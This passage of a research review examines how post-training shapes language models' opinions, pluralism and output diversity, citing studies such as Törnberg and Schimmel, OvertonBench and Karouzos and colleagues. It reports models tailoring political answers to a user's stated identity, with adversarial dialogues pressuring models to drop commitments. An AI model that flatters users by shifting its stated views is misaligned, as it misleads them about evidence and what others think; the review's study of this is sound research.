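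where N is the number of answer options, usually in order from one extreme to the other. W is the Wasserstein distance: the smallest average number of steps along the scale that would turn the model's distribution of answers into the public's. Suppose 60% of the public say yes to a question and 40% say no. A model that says yes 60% of the time scores 1. One that splits evenly scores 0.9, and one that always says yes scores only 0.6. A model can therefore match the public badly because it follows the majority too closely.

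OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matched public opinion less closely than the base model davinci. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. On contentious topics, it gave the most common answers of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the range of opinion within those groups. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

This looks like an exaggeration of the majority view within certain groups rather than across the country. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's trained models were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. Santurkar and colleagues note that this second profile resembles the published demographics of InstructGPT's contractors. They couldn't confirm the link because OpenAI hadn't disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. The shift isn't inevitable,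 since a model that another company, AI21 Labs, had tuned with human feedback still resembled the base models.

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, repeated the comparison with six newer models and 1,540 Pew questions. All six were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most questions, by a small margin: between 57 and 63% of them. They then repeated 500 of the most partisan questions with an opening line about who was asking:

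| Who is asking | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
| --- | --- |
| No information | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The models' apparent politics depended heavily on the user. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that even their answers to an unidentified user are partly sycophantic. When asked which answer this user wanted to hear, the models chose, 75% of the time, the one Democrats prefer. They mostly described the user as a researcher, a pollster or an academic.

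That explanation is plausible, but a model's report of what a user wants may not reflect what produced its answer. The opening line was also ambiguous, because "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" could be a request to answer like a conservative Republican. A model that did so would be following an instruction rather than flattering the user.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models were closer to public opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile than in Myanmar or Egypt. Asking questions in a country's own language usually brought the models' answers closer to public opinion there.

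Surveys of finished models can't show whether training enlarged a majority that was already in the data, because outsiders don't know what opinions the data contained. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, therefore built the data themselves. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They trained three base models on mixtures in which the share of examples giving one group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%.

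On the questions covered in training, the models' answers were more lopsided than the data. This happened with SFT alone and with every tested combination of SFT, DPO and GRPO, although the effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO. On other questions, the models also shifted towards the majority, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, they still favoured whichever group was more common in the data but mostly stopped exaggerating its share.

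Ordinary preference data may not contain such clear differences of opinion. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration and abortion throughout training. SFT largely set the stances, and preference training usually changed them much less. The chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets tended to take nearly the same position, so the models could learn little from them about which position to prefer. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting changes minimal, which seems too strong, because one preference method raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 percentage points, almost entirely by replacing neutral ones. When the researchers built pairs whose answers clearly differed in stance, preference training could change the models' positions substantially.

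### Do models hold to scientific consensus?

When a user rejects the consensus on a settled scientific question, recent models mostly side with the experts. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three open models with sceptical users on climate change, vaccines and evolution. It describes the models as robust to scepticism, but for the wrong reasons. It also separates changes in stance from changes in style. A model can adopt a more conciliatory tone towards a sceptic and still give the same verdict.

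*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) gave four models claims that conflicted with their own answers, while varying the authority of the source and the strength of the evidence. On topics with a firm consensus, such as vaccines, the models mostly didn't move. Llama was a partial exception, moving towards false claims about genetically modified food and 5G even when the source was Reddit and the evidence was a pilot study. On less settled questions, such as the benefits of stretching or ice baths, models often moved away from the conflicting claim, most strongly when the source and evidence were weak.

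Sustained argument sways models more than a single claim does. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tested models in long adversarial dialogues designed to make them give up basic commitments. All the models tested in autumn 2025 were vulnerable. Newer flagship models resisted social pressure better, and some explained what was wrong with a manipulative premise or refused to continue. But the newer models were still vulnerable to challenges about how they could know what they asserted and about the terms of the argument itself.

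But these tests don't measure whether models revise an accepted view when they should. A model that never gave up a consensus view would do very well on all of them, and would be wrong whenever the consensus was. Resisting a false claim about vaccines is correct whether the model has weighed the evidence or is repeating what doctors say, and giving in to a clever argument against a true belief isn't open-mindedness.

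Researchers could test this with scientific findings that experts overturned after a model's training data ended. They would show the model the studies that changed the experts' minds, along with equally polished studies that support the wrong conclusion, and see whether it could tell them apart. Testing the same model before and after preference training would show whether the training made it less likely to change its answers in response to evidence.

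### Which target, and when?

Conformity to the user has the most support, but it occurs only when the user reveals a view and a reward or prompt encourages agreement. In the free will example, a user who calls compatibilism a dodge pulls the model towards the minority position. The model may then produce the argument against compatibilism that evaluators would supposedly have trained out of it. This hardly shows independence, since the model would defend compatibilism to a user who believed in it.

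There is good evidence that models conform to the majority of evaluators when the training examples take opposite sides of the same question. But few paid raters will have compared a defence of compatibilism with an attack on it, so the majority's view of free will may have little influence on the model, unless the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) already take a side.

Models defend expert consensus on famous scientific questions, but this doesn't show that preference training made them conform, because they could have learned the consensus from the text they were trained on, and it is usually true. Free will is a harder case because most philosophers favor one view, but the question is unsettled. A model that sides with the majority could be conforming to it or could have reached the same view by weighing the arguments.

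If the user gives no hint of a view and the evaluators never compared the positions, typical text is the most likely remaining influence on the model's answer. Judging by the HelpSteer ratings, typical text affects wording far more than conclusions.

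## Do trained models summarise positions instead of taking one?

When people disagree about a question, a model can describe the positions of the user, the majority and the experts instead of siding with one of them. If a user asks for its best judgment on free will, it might explain compatibilism, give the main argument against it and add that philosophers still disagree. The user may learn more from this answer than from an essay for one side, but it doesn't give them the judgment they asked for.

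*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines two kinds of pluralism that are useful here. A model has Overton pluralism if a single answer presents every reasonable position. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as people in some chosen population do.

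*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates the difference with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions and 20% want to keep things as they are. With Overton pluralism, every answer describes all three positions. With distributional pluralism, each person sees only one position. If ten people ask, about five get an answer in favour of broad expansion, three get one in favour of expansion with exemptions and two get one in favour of the status quo.

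Training could therefore make a model's answers much more alike while making each answer cover more positions. A measure of how much the answers differ from one another would detect only the loss of variety between answers.

Overton pluralism is also compatible with complete conformity. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is "suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence" for it or if a significant share of the population would agree with it. They suggest surveying people as one way to find the reasonable answers. A new argument that no respondent has thought of won't appear in the survey, so a model could cover the whole Overton window without including it.

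### Llama 2 before and after training

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) tested whether training replaces the first kind of pluralism with the second. They compared the smallest versions (7 billion parameters) of the base model Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat, the assistant Meta made from it.

Each model answered 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, five times each. GPT-4 labelled every answer "yes", "no", "both" if it presented both perspectives, or "other" if it was off topic or didn't answer. The base model mostly took one side and rarely presented both, but after training, most answers presented both. Llama 2 Chat's five answers to a question also had the same label more often than the base model's did.

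The wording became more alike too. Lake and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of word stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either. They also had GPT-4 score the answers for depth:

| Model | Similarity between its answers | Length (base model = 1) | Depth (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 base with instructions and examples in the prompt | 0.23 | 5.5 | 3.2 |
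| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 11.1 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

The base model's answers were only a sentence or two long, which left little room to present both sides, so part of the shift towards "both" may come from longer answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were the most alike but only about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's, so a model can become consistent without giving comprehensive answers.

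To test whether training had removed useful content, Lake and colleagues used a separate set of 50 open-ended questions, such as who the greatest woman in history is. For each answer from Llama 2 Chat, they drew five from the base model. GPT-4 then scored how fully the chat answer covered each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer were usually unhelpful. In one example, the missing content was a block of JSON, a data format. Lake and colleagues concluded that training had suppressed little useful information, and that one chat answer could contain what a user would otherwise have to collect from several base answers.

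This is good evidence that a drop in variety can overstate how much content is lost. It is weaker evidence about the loss of unusual ideas, because GPT-4 judged what was helpful. If AI judges underrate unexpected ideas, GPT-4 would have scored those ideas as unhelpful, and the test would have counted their loss as the removal of unhelpful content.

Five samples are also too few to catch rare ideas. If the base model makes an unusual argument 2% of the time, that argument would appear among the five answers for about five of the 50 questions. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes improbable words even less likely. If a single word decided whether the model made the unusual argument, the chance would fall from 2% to about 0.04%. The comparison would therefore have missed most of the ideas that matter to the claim about originality.

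Llama 2 is from 2023, and Lake and colleagues warned that larger models might behave differently. They also showed that much of the chat model's behaviour was already available in the base model. The base model imitated Llama 2 Chat most closely when its prompt included examples of the chat model's answers and a summary of the answer it should give. On the open-ended questions, the closest of five such answers shared an average of 33% of its word stems with a chat answer, compared with 34% between two chat answers. The prompt gave the base model a lot of help, but the model could evidently summarise positions in this way without any change to its weights.

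### A better answer or a missing judgment?

On a favourable reading of these results, the summary is a better answer. Suppose a base model defends compatibilism in 60% of its answers and attacks it in 40%. Someone who asks five times has a 91% chance of seeing both sides, but hardly anyone asks that often. A summary gives both sides at once and can compare them, which separate answers usually don't.

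On a less favourable reading, the trained model no longer takes a position. It summarises familiar positions and leaves out the unusual arguments that the base model sometimes produced. The user sees more positions than before, but none is developed enough for the user to judge whether it works.

The stance labels don't distinguish between these readings. Under Lake and colleagues' definition, an answer that sets out both sides would seem to count as "both" whether it then argues that compatibilism is false or tells the user to decide.

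Some of the 434 questions also don't call for balance, such as one about whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Presenting two sides as equally credible would make that answer worse, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window can produce this kind of false balance. They suggest stating each position and how much support it has. An answer that did this could cover a broad range of positions and still reach a conclusion.

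After the summary, the user could learn more by asking which side has the better argument. If the model gives a reasoned verdict, and changes it when someone fixes or introduces a flaw in one of the arguments, then the summary was only its default format. If it repeats the summary, or picks the accepted view however the arguments change, then the less favourable reading is probably right.

The user could also ask for the strongest case against compatibilism. Sorensen and colleagues use the term steerable pluralism for a model's ability to represent a perspective faithfully on request. A model that does this well still has the arguments it would need for a committed answer, even if it doesn't offer one unprompted. But steerability doesn't help users with arguments they have never heard of, because they have to know that a position exists before they can ask for it.

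### How many views do the answers cover?

Summaries that lose little should at least include the views people hold. There has been little work on whether they do. Of the 29 studies that met the strictest criteria in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, only four were about Overton pluralism.

The most direct measurement is OvertonBench, which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025). They recruited 1,208 people to represent the US population and used 60 questions, 15 on politics and 45 on values and everyday life. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' statements.

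The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4, which meant "mostly represented". The score for a question is

coverage = viewpoints covered / viewpoints found

A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the share of participants who hold it. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covers only two of them, held by 61% and 5% of participants, scores 0.33 (2/6) unweighted and 0.66 weighted.

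Averaged over all the questions, the scores were as follows:

| Answer | Unweighted | Weighted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| All eight models pooled | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical answer covering one viewpoint (the largest, for the weighted score) | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Even when the eight models were pooled, so that a viewpoint counted as covered if any of them covered it, almost a third of the viewpoints were missing. Seven of the eight models also had a lower weighted score than a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group. On gun control, seven models covered none of the viewpoints. The majority often didn't feel represented either, which doesn't fit the idea that models simply repeat the majority's opinion.

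Participants rated how well the whole answer represented them, so someone might give a low rating to an answer that described their view accurately but gave equal space to the opposite one. A score of 0.39 therefore doesn't mean that the answers left out 61% of the views.

Some viewpoints were also held by very few people. On a question about whether Russia is an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight viewpoints, but those four groups together made up 6.8% of participants. With about 60 people per question, that is roughly four people, or one per viewpoint. One person's high rating is enough to cover such a viewpoint, while a large group's average rating has to be high. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that differences of opinion within large groups may explain why models often missed the majority view.

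They also compared coverage with people's judgments of neutrality from an earlier study of political slant. Across seven models, those judged more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (a correlation of −0.41). With so few models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance, though it is plausible that a centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out the positions people argue about.

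Poole-Dayan and colleagues used an AI judge to predict how people would rate three models released in the second half of 2025 on the political questions. Grok 4 scored 0.35 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.33, close to the best of the older models, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.19, the lowest of any model. Newer models were therefore not consistently better. However, when the researchers checked the judge against people's ratings, it had overrated Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 0.10, which is large compared with the differences between most models.

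Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, collected viewpoints from about 1,200 Reddit threads. Their method, PluralEval, splits the comments into single opinions, groups similar ones and has an AI judge check which groups a model's answers express. The models covered fewer of the opinions when the prompt revealed the user's belief. The balance of a summary can therefore depend on whether the user hints at a view, much like the stances discussed above.

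The user's belief also affected the models' answers about what other people think. Mundada and colleagues told their peer reviewers that, for a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time when the user stated no belief and 71.2% when the user stated one. A user might then get a distorted picture of how widely others share their view, as well as a less balanced answer.

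Reddit users aren't representative of the public, and PluralEval's judge is lenient. It agreed with human raters on 80 of 100 sampled pairs, and most of its errors came from accepting an opinion that was related to the right one but subtly different. One reviewer objected that the method adds up coverage over several answers, although users normally see only one. This makes it a poor test of Overton pluralism within a single summary.

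A summary can mention every consideration and still miss how people combine them. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and models, and found that the models covered whole perspectives much less well than individual topics. In the free will case, a model might mention determinism, control and moral responsibility without combining them as a particular philosopher would. Having the models write as different personas increased topic coverage more than raising the temperature did.

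The usual scores also don't show which views a model leaves out. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticises earlier work on Overton pluralism for not discussing which topics fall outside a model's window. A model that omitted one view at random from each answer could score the same as one that always omitted the same view, but only the second would keep a view from users altogether.

Neither OvertonBench nor PluralEval can show that preference training caused the gaps. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested only finished assistants, and a reviewer of PluralEval suggested adding a comparison of open models before and after preference training. Both benchmarks also measure how well models restate opinions people already hold, so a model with perfect coverage could still be unable to produce an argument that would surprise any participant.

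### Did the developers ask for balance?

Companies also write down how they want their models to handle disagreement. If a company asks for balanced answers and gets them, the balance alone isn't evidence that ratings produced it by accident.

OpenAI addresses this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the rules in an earlier version, including "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum". A model could follow the first rule by summarising a debate, while the second seems to be about representing particular positions, including unpopular ones.

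OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Two matter most here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and where it is uncertain. Human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves".

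A model asked about free will could serve both values by explaining the arguments and leaving the conclusion to the user. But if it has good grounds for thinking one argument fails, being truthful would mean saying so, and a survey that left this out wouldn't satisfy the policy, even if it looked neutral.

The new wording of OpenAI's Model Spec probably explains little about the models people use now. OpenAI said that current models don't yet fully reflect it, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

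OpenAI has gone beyond general principles on politics by measuring political bias in ChatGPT. The news report *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* describes the company's effort to stop ChatGPT from acting as if it had political opinions of its own. The measure also counts one-sided coverage of contested topics as a fault. A model that became less willing to take sides on abortion under this measure would be doing what OpenAI wanted.

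Poole-Dayan and colleagues quote Meta's similar aim for Llama 4, which was to make sure that the model "can understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue". Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.38 on OvertonBench, and the older Llama 3.3 scored 0.40. The difference is too small to mean much, but there is no sign that the policy made more people feel represented. Two sides may also be too few when a question has six or more viewpoints.

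Written instructions can have an effect without any ratings. In the experiment by Lake and colleagues, a prompt made the base model's answers longer and more consistent. The prompt instructed the model to be socially responsible and allowed it to refuse some controversial topics, but it also contained example answers, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the instructions.

In ordinary training, the effects of company policy and evaluators' taste are hard to separate because both can reach the model through the evaluators' judgments. A company may tell its contractors to prefer balanced answers, or include balance in an AI judge's criteria. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their own instructions had made InstructGPT hedge. But evaluators may also prefer balanced answers without being told to. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that RLHF could push models towards Overton pluralism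 simply because users like it. A taste for vague answers would push models in the same direction.

Opinionatedness fell very little in PRISM-X, which is slight evidence against ratings being the main reason models summarise positions instead of taking one, although that model had already been through preference training.

A cleaner experiment would have two groups of evaluators judge the same pairs of answers. The researchers would tell one group to prefer balanced answers and the other only to choose the better answer, then train a copy of the same model on each group's choices. If both copies summarised positions more often than the original model, the evaluators' own taste would be enough to explain the change. If only the copy trained on the choices of the group told to prefer balance did so, the instructions would be the better explanation.

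Comparing topics would be easier. A policy of political neutrality should make models noncommittal about abortion and immigration, but not about free will or the merits of a novel. If they avoid judgments on those questions too, evaluators may prefer noncommittal answers in general, or the effects of the political training may have spread to other subjects. In the second case, developers would have deliberately trained the model for Overton pluralism or neutrality on one set of questions and unintentionally changed its answers to others.

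## Which stage of training makes answers narrower?

If preference training makes models conform, answers should become narrower mainly at that stage. Robert Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues provided well-known early support for this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained seven-billion-parameter models to summarise text, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with RLHF. RLHF made a model's summaries more alike, both for the same text and across different texts. But they found no meaningful difference in diversity on instruction following.

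Studies that compared RLHF models with SFT models could measure only the diversity that RLHF removed. SFT might already have removed much more. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) point out that earlier studies attributed the loss of diversity to different stages: DPO for stories, the reward step for creative tasks and SFT for reasoning. Those studies also used different models and data, so the disagreement is hard to interpret.

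### One base model, three routes

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. All 13 have seven billion parameters and share a base model. The Think line is trained to reason before answering, and two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote its roughly 2.3 million SFT examples. The Instruct line answers directly, and its SFT examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developers made six more models, called RL-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

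Each model answered every prompt 16 times, on 15 tasks that ranged from school maths and programming to stories and contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues stripped out the written reasoning and compared only the final answers. They used another network to turn each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured diversity as

1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers

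Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the score is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The base model averaged 0.32. These are the changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
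| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

By a related measure, 16 answers from the base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct answers, while 16 from either finished model contained about 1.8. Both models lost more variety during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before any preference training, than in the later stages combined.

### What the percentages hide

An early stage has more variety to remove than a late one. In the Instruct line, DPO removed 37% of the variety that SFT had left (23 of 62 points), almost the same proportion as the 38% that SFT removed. In the Think line, DPO removed about 11% (4 of 38 points). If developers could run DPO first, each stage's share of the loss might be quite different.

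The Instruct line started its SFT from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model. That first round of SFT had already cut diversity from 100 to 38. The second round raised it to 62, DPO lowered it to 39, and it ended at 34. The 38% loss attributed to SFT is therefore the net result of a 62-point drop and a 24-point recovery.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data. In their account, two teachers with similar training write similar answers, so a model that imitates them learns a narrow style. This is plausible, and it would explain why examples from more sources brought some variety back. But the lines differ in several other ways, such as whether the examples contain reasoning, and nobody trained two models that differed only in the number of teachers. Some of that variety might have come back after retraining a narrow model on any new data.

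It is also unclear whose preferences the DPO stage represents. Many of the pairs came from Delta Learning, which in its original form takes answers from a stronger and a weaker model and labels the stronger model's answer as preferred, without needing an evaluator to compare them. The Instruct line added pairs judged by a GPT model. The losses at this stage are therefore evidence about what DPO does with such pairs, but only weak evidence about human taste.

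Reasoning before answering might make final answers more alike, so Karouzos and colleagues also ran the Think models with reasoning switched off. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the checkable tasks they list, and on most tasks the answers stayed about as similar as before. They conclude that variety didn't recover anywhere, but their diversity score for the finished Think model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The model's news summaries also became much worse without reasoning, so some of this variety may just come from bad summaries.

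### The stage depends on the task

The averages combine tasks with very different patterns. Here are the changes in the Instruct line for six of the tasks, worked out from the diversity scores and again as percentages of the base model's diversity:

| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values and contested questions (PRISM) | −65 | −11 | −1 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −49 | −9 | −4 |
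| Open-ended instructions (Alpaca) | −47 | −16 | −2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 |
| Popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −7 | −48 | −12 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 |

DPO removed more than half of the base model's variety in news summaries, which fits what Robert Kirk and colleagues found for RLHF. But the preference stage seems to matter unusually much for summarising. On contested questions, which are the most like the question about free will, SFT removed about six times as much variety as DPO.

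This score can fall even when the answers reach different conclusions. Two essays with opposite verdicts on free will may have similar vectors because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also used a classifier that judges whether one answer supports or contradicts another. The resulting score is below 1 when answers tend to support each other and above 1 when they tend to contradict each other. On the PRISM questions, the Instruct line fell from 1.09 to 0.93 during SFT and then rose slightly to 0.97 after DPO. The Think line fell to 1.04 and then rose to 1.07. So SFT made the answers agree more, and DPO if anything made them agree slightly less.

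This is the closest the study comes to measuring whether opinions narrow, and the result is evidence against blaming the preference stage. The classifier is a rough tool, though, because it was trained on single sentences rather than essays. Karouzos and colleagues also can't tell whether contradictory answers reflect a real range of views or mere inconsistency.

In stories, the score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.72 after the Instruct line's SFT and 0.80 after DPO, while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.28 and then 0.23. If DPO had mainly taught the model to reuse stock phrases, the phrasing score should have fallen. Repetitive text from the base model may account for some of the rise between the base model and SFT, but it can't explain the increase from 0.72 to 0.80.

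On TruthfulQA, which asks about things that many people get wrong, DPO caused most of the narrowing. The answers did not converge on the truth. For every model, the most common of 16 answers was right less often than a single answer chosen by taking the most likely word at each step. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the models settle on the misconception that the question was designed to test. Since the most common answer was less accurate for every model, preference training can't be the only cause.

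### Lost mistakes and lost ideas

When a model makes fewer mistakes, its answers also become less varied, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all answers and among only the correct ones. For example, if the first score falls by 0.20 and the second by 0.12, 60% of the narrowing also occurs among correct answers, and the rest comes from making fewer mistakes.

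The share that remained among correct answers was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64% on maths, 38% on one set of programming problems and less than 10% on another. These figures depend on the measure. When the researchers compared the structure of programs instead of their vectors, the Think model's correct solutions looked much more uniform than the base model's, even on the problems with the lowest share. The researchers could measure variety among correct answers only on prompts where a model gave at least two, which leaves out many of the hardest prompts for the base model.

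When a model's correct answers become less varied, a user gains less from asking the same question repeatedly. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by about 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve because it was already right 93% of the time, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, reached a more favourable conclusion about preference training. They found that preference-trained models produced more distinct valid programs than SFT or base models. The team wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but not what the program should do with it, and each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input.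 Two valid programs counted as the same if they always gave the same outputs.

Most of this advantage came from producing more programs that worked. Among valid programs alone, Shypula and colleagues found more repetition in the preference-trained models' output than in the SFT models'. Suppose an SFT model writes 32 programs, of which 10 are valid and 9 of those are distinct. A preference-trained model also writes 32, of which 24 are valid and 15 of those are distinct. The preference-trained model gives the user more distinct programs, but only 63% of its valid programs are distinct, compared with 90% for the SFT model.

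Someone who samples many answers and discards the bad ones is better off with the preference-trained model. But a rare good idea may still have become rarer, and a count of distinct valid programs doesn't show which ones disappeared.

Preference-trained models also did better on stories once Shypula and colleagues took quality into account. But an AI judge scored both the quality and the similarity of the stories, so if AI judges favour the kind of story that preference training produces, this method will overstate how much useful variety survives. No one can split the losses on the PRISM questions in the same way, because there is no agreed list of wrong answers to remove.

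### When a program gives the reward

Training on verifiable rewards doesn't use evaluators' opinions, but it can still narrow answers. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. Karouzos and colleagues think the reward concentrated the model on the dominant correct method. In the Think line, the same kind of training slightly increased variety on most tasks, perhaps because SFT had left so little variety to remove.

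The type of reward also seems to matter. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, while one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%. But on Alpaca's open-ended instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models kept only about half.

The 93% average does not show that reinforcement learning is harmless, because by two measures training had changed the RL-Zero models very little. They were right on 50 to 61% of GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model, and an AI judge rated their stories no better than the base model's. All of these models, including the base model, solved at least 94% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, so they could already find the answers, but not reliably.

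### Other models, other measures

The stage that narrows answers most also varies among other open models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. On a story-writing task, the branching factor of the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters fell by 42.3% during SFT and 20.5% during DPO. The 13-billion-parameter version had the larger drop during DPO, at 25.6%, compared with 14.9% during SFT. The same laboratory made both models, so even with similar training recipes, the stage that narrows answers more can differ.

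The study also covered models from another open project, RLHFlow, which applied several preference methods to the same SFT model. The branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during SFT. DPO and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO each lowered it to 2.17. An iterative version of DPO, which keeps collecting preferences on the model's latest answers, preserved some of the variety that the other two methods removed.

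Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured diversity by showing a base model nine of ten answers to a prompt and recording how well it predicted the tenth, which is easier when the answers repeat each other. They multiplied the result by a measure of how plausible each answer was on its own, so that gibberish wouldn't count as diverse. For the smaller OLMo-2 model, the score on one set of prompts fell from 0.481 to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. On a second set, chosen to invite varied answers, it fell from 0.481 to 0.369, 0.312 and 0.303 after the same stages.

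Khoriaty and colleagues gave the base model plain prompts and the other models chat-formatted ones, so the format may account for some of the drop at SFT. They also limited answers to 100 tokens, and assistants' answers may be most alike near the beginning.

To compare these results, we can work out how much of the combined loss from SFT and preference training occurred at the preference stage:

| Models and measure | Share lost at the preference stage |
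| --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% |
| OLMo-2 7B, stories (*LLM Probability Concentration*) | 22–33% |
| OLMo-2 13B, stories (*LLM Probability Concentration*) | 59–63% |
| RLHFlow, stories (*LLM Probability Concentration*) | 10% |
| OLMo-2 7B, general prompts (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 22% |
| OLMo-2 7B, prompts inviting variety (Khoriaty and colleagues) | 34% |

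(The OLMo-2 story results have a range because the published percentages could refer either to the base model or to the model from the stage before.)

### Does imitation always narrow?

A model that matched its SFT examples perfectly would be exactly as varied as they are. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this into a bound. Let C be the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match. Then

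|C(model) − C(data)| ≤ √KL(data ‖ model)

SFT reduces the KL divergence on the right. If the divergence falls to 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

They tested this by training four small assistant models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. They then divided C for each model by C for people in the same demographic group. If 60% of a group say yes and 40% say no, two people agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, so a model that always says yes has a ratio of 1/0.52, or about 1.9. Three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers were much less varied than people's. After roughly 3,000 training examples, the typical ratio for every model on every survey was within 10% of 1.

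SFT can also narrow a model that starts out varied enough. The fourth model started close to the human level, but its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22 early in training before falling again. In a separate test on programming problems, SFT on human solutions moved all four models towards the human level, although two had started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied.

So given enough data, imitation can make a model's answers narrower or more varied, depending on how varied the examples are compared with the model's own answers. Skobelev and colleagues didn't test preference training, and matching the spread of survey answers is much easier than preserving unusual arguments in essays. Still, their results make the narrow range of the teachers' answers a better explanation for the Think line's loss of variety than anything inherent in SFT.

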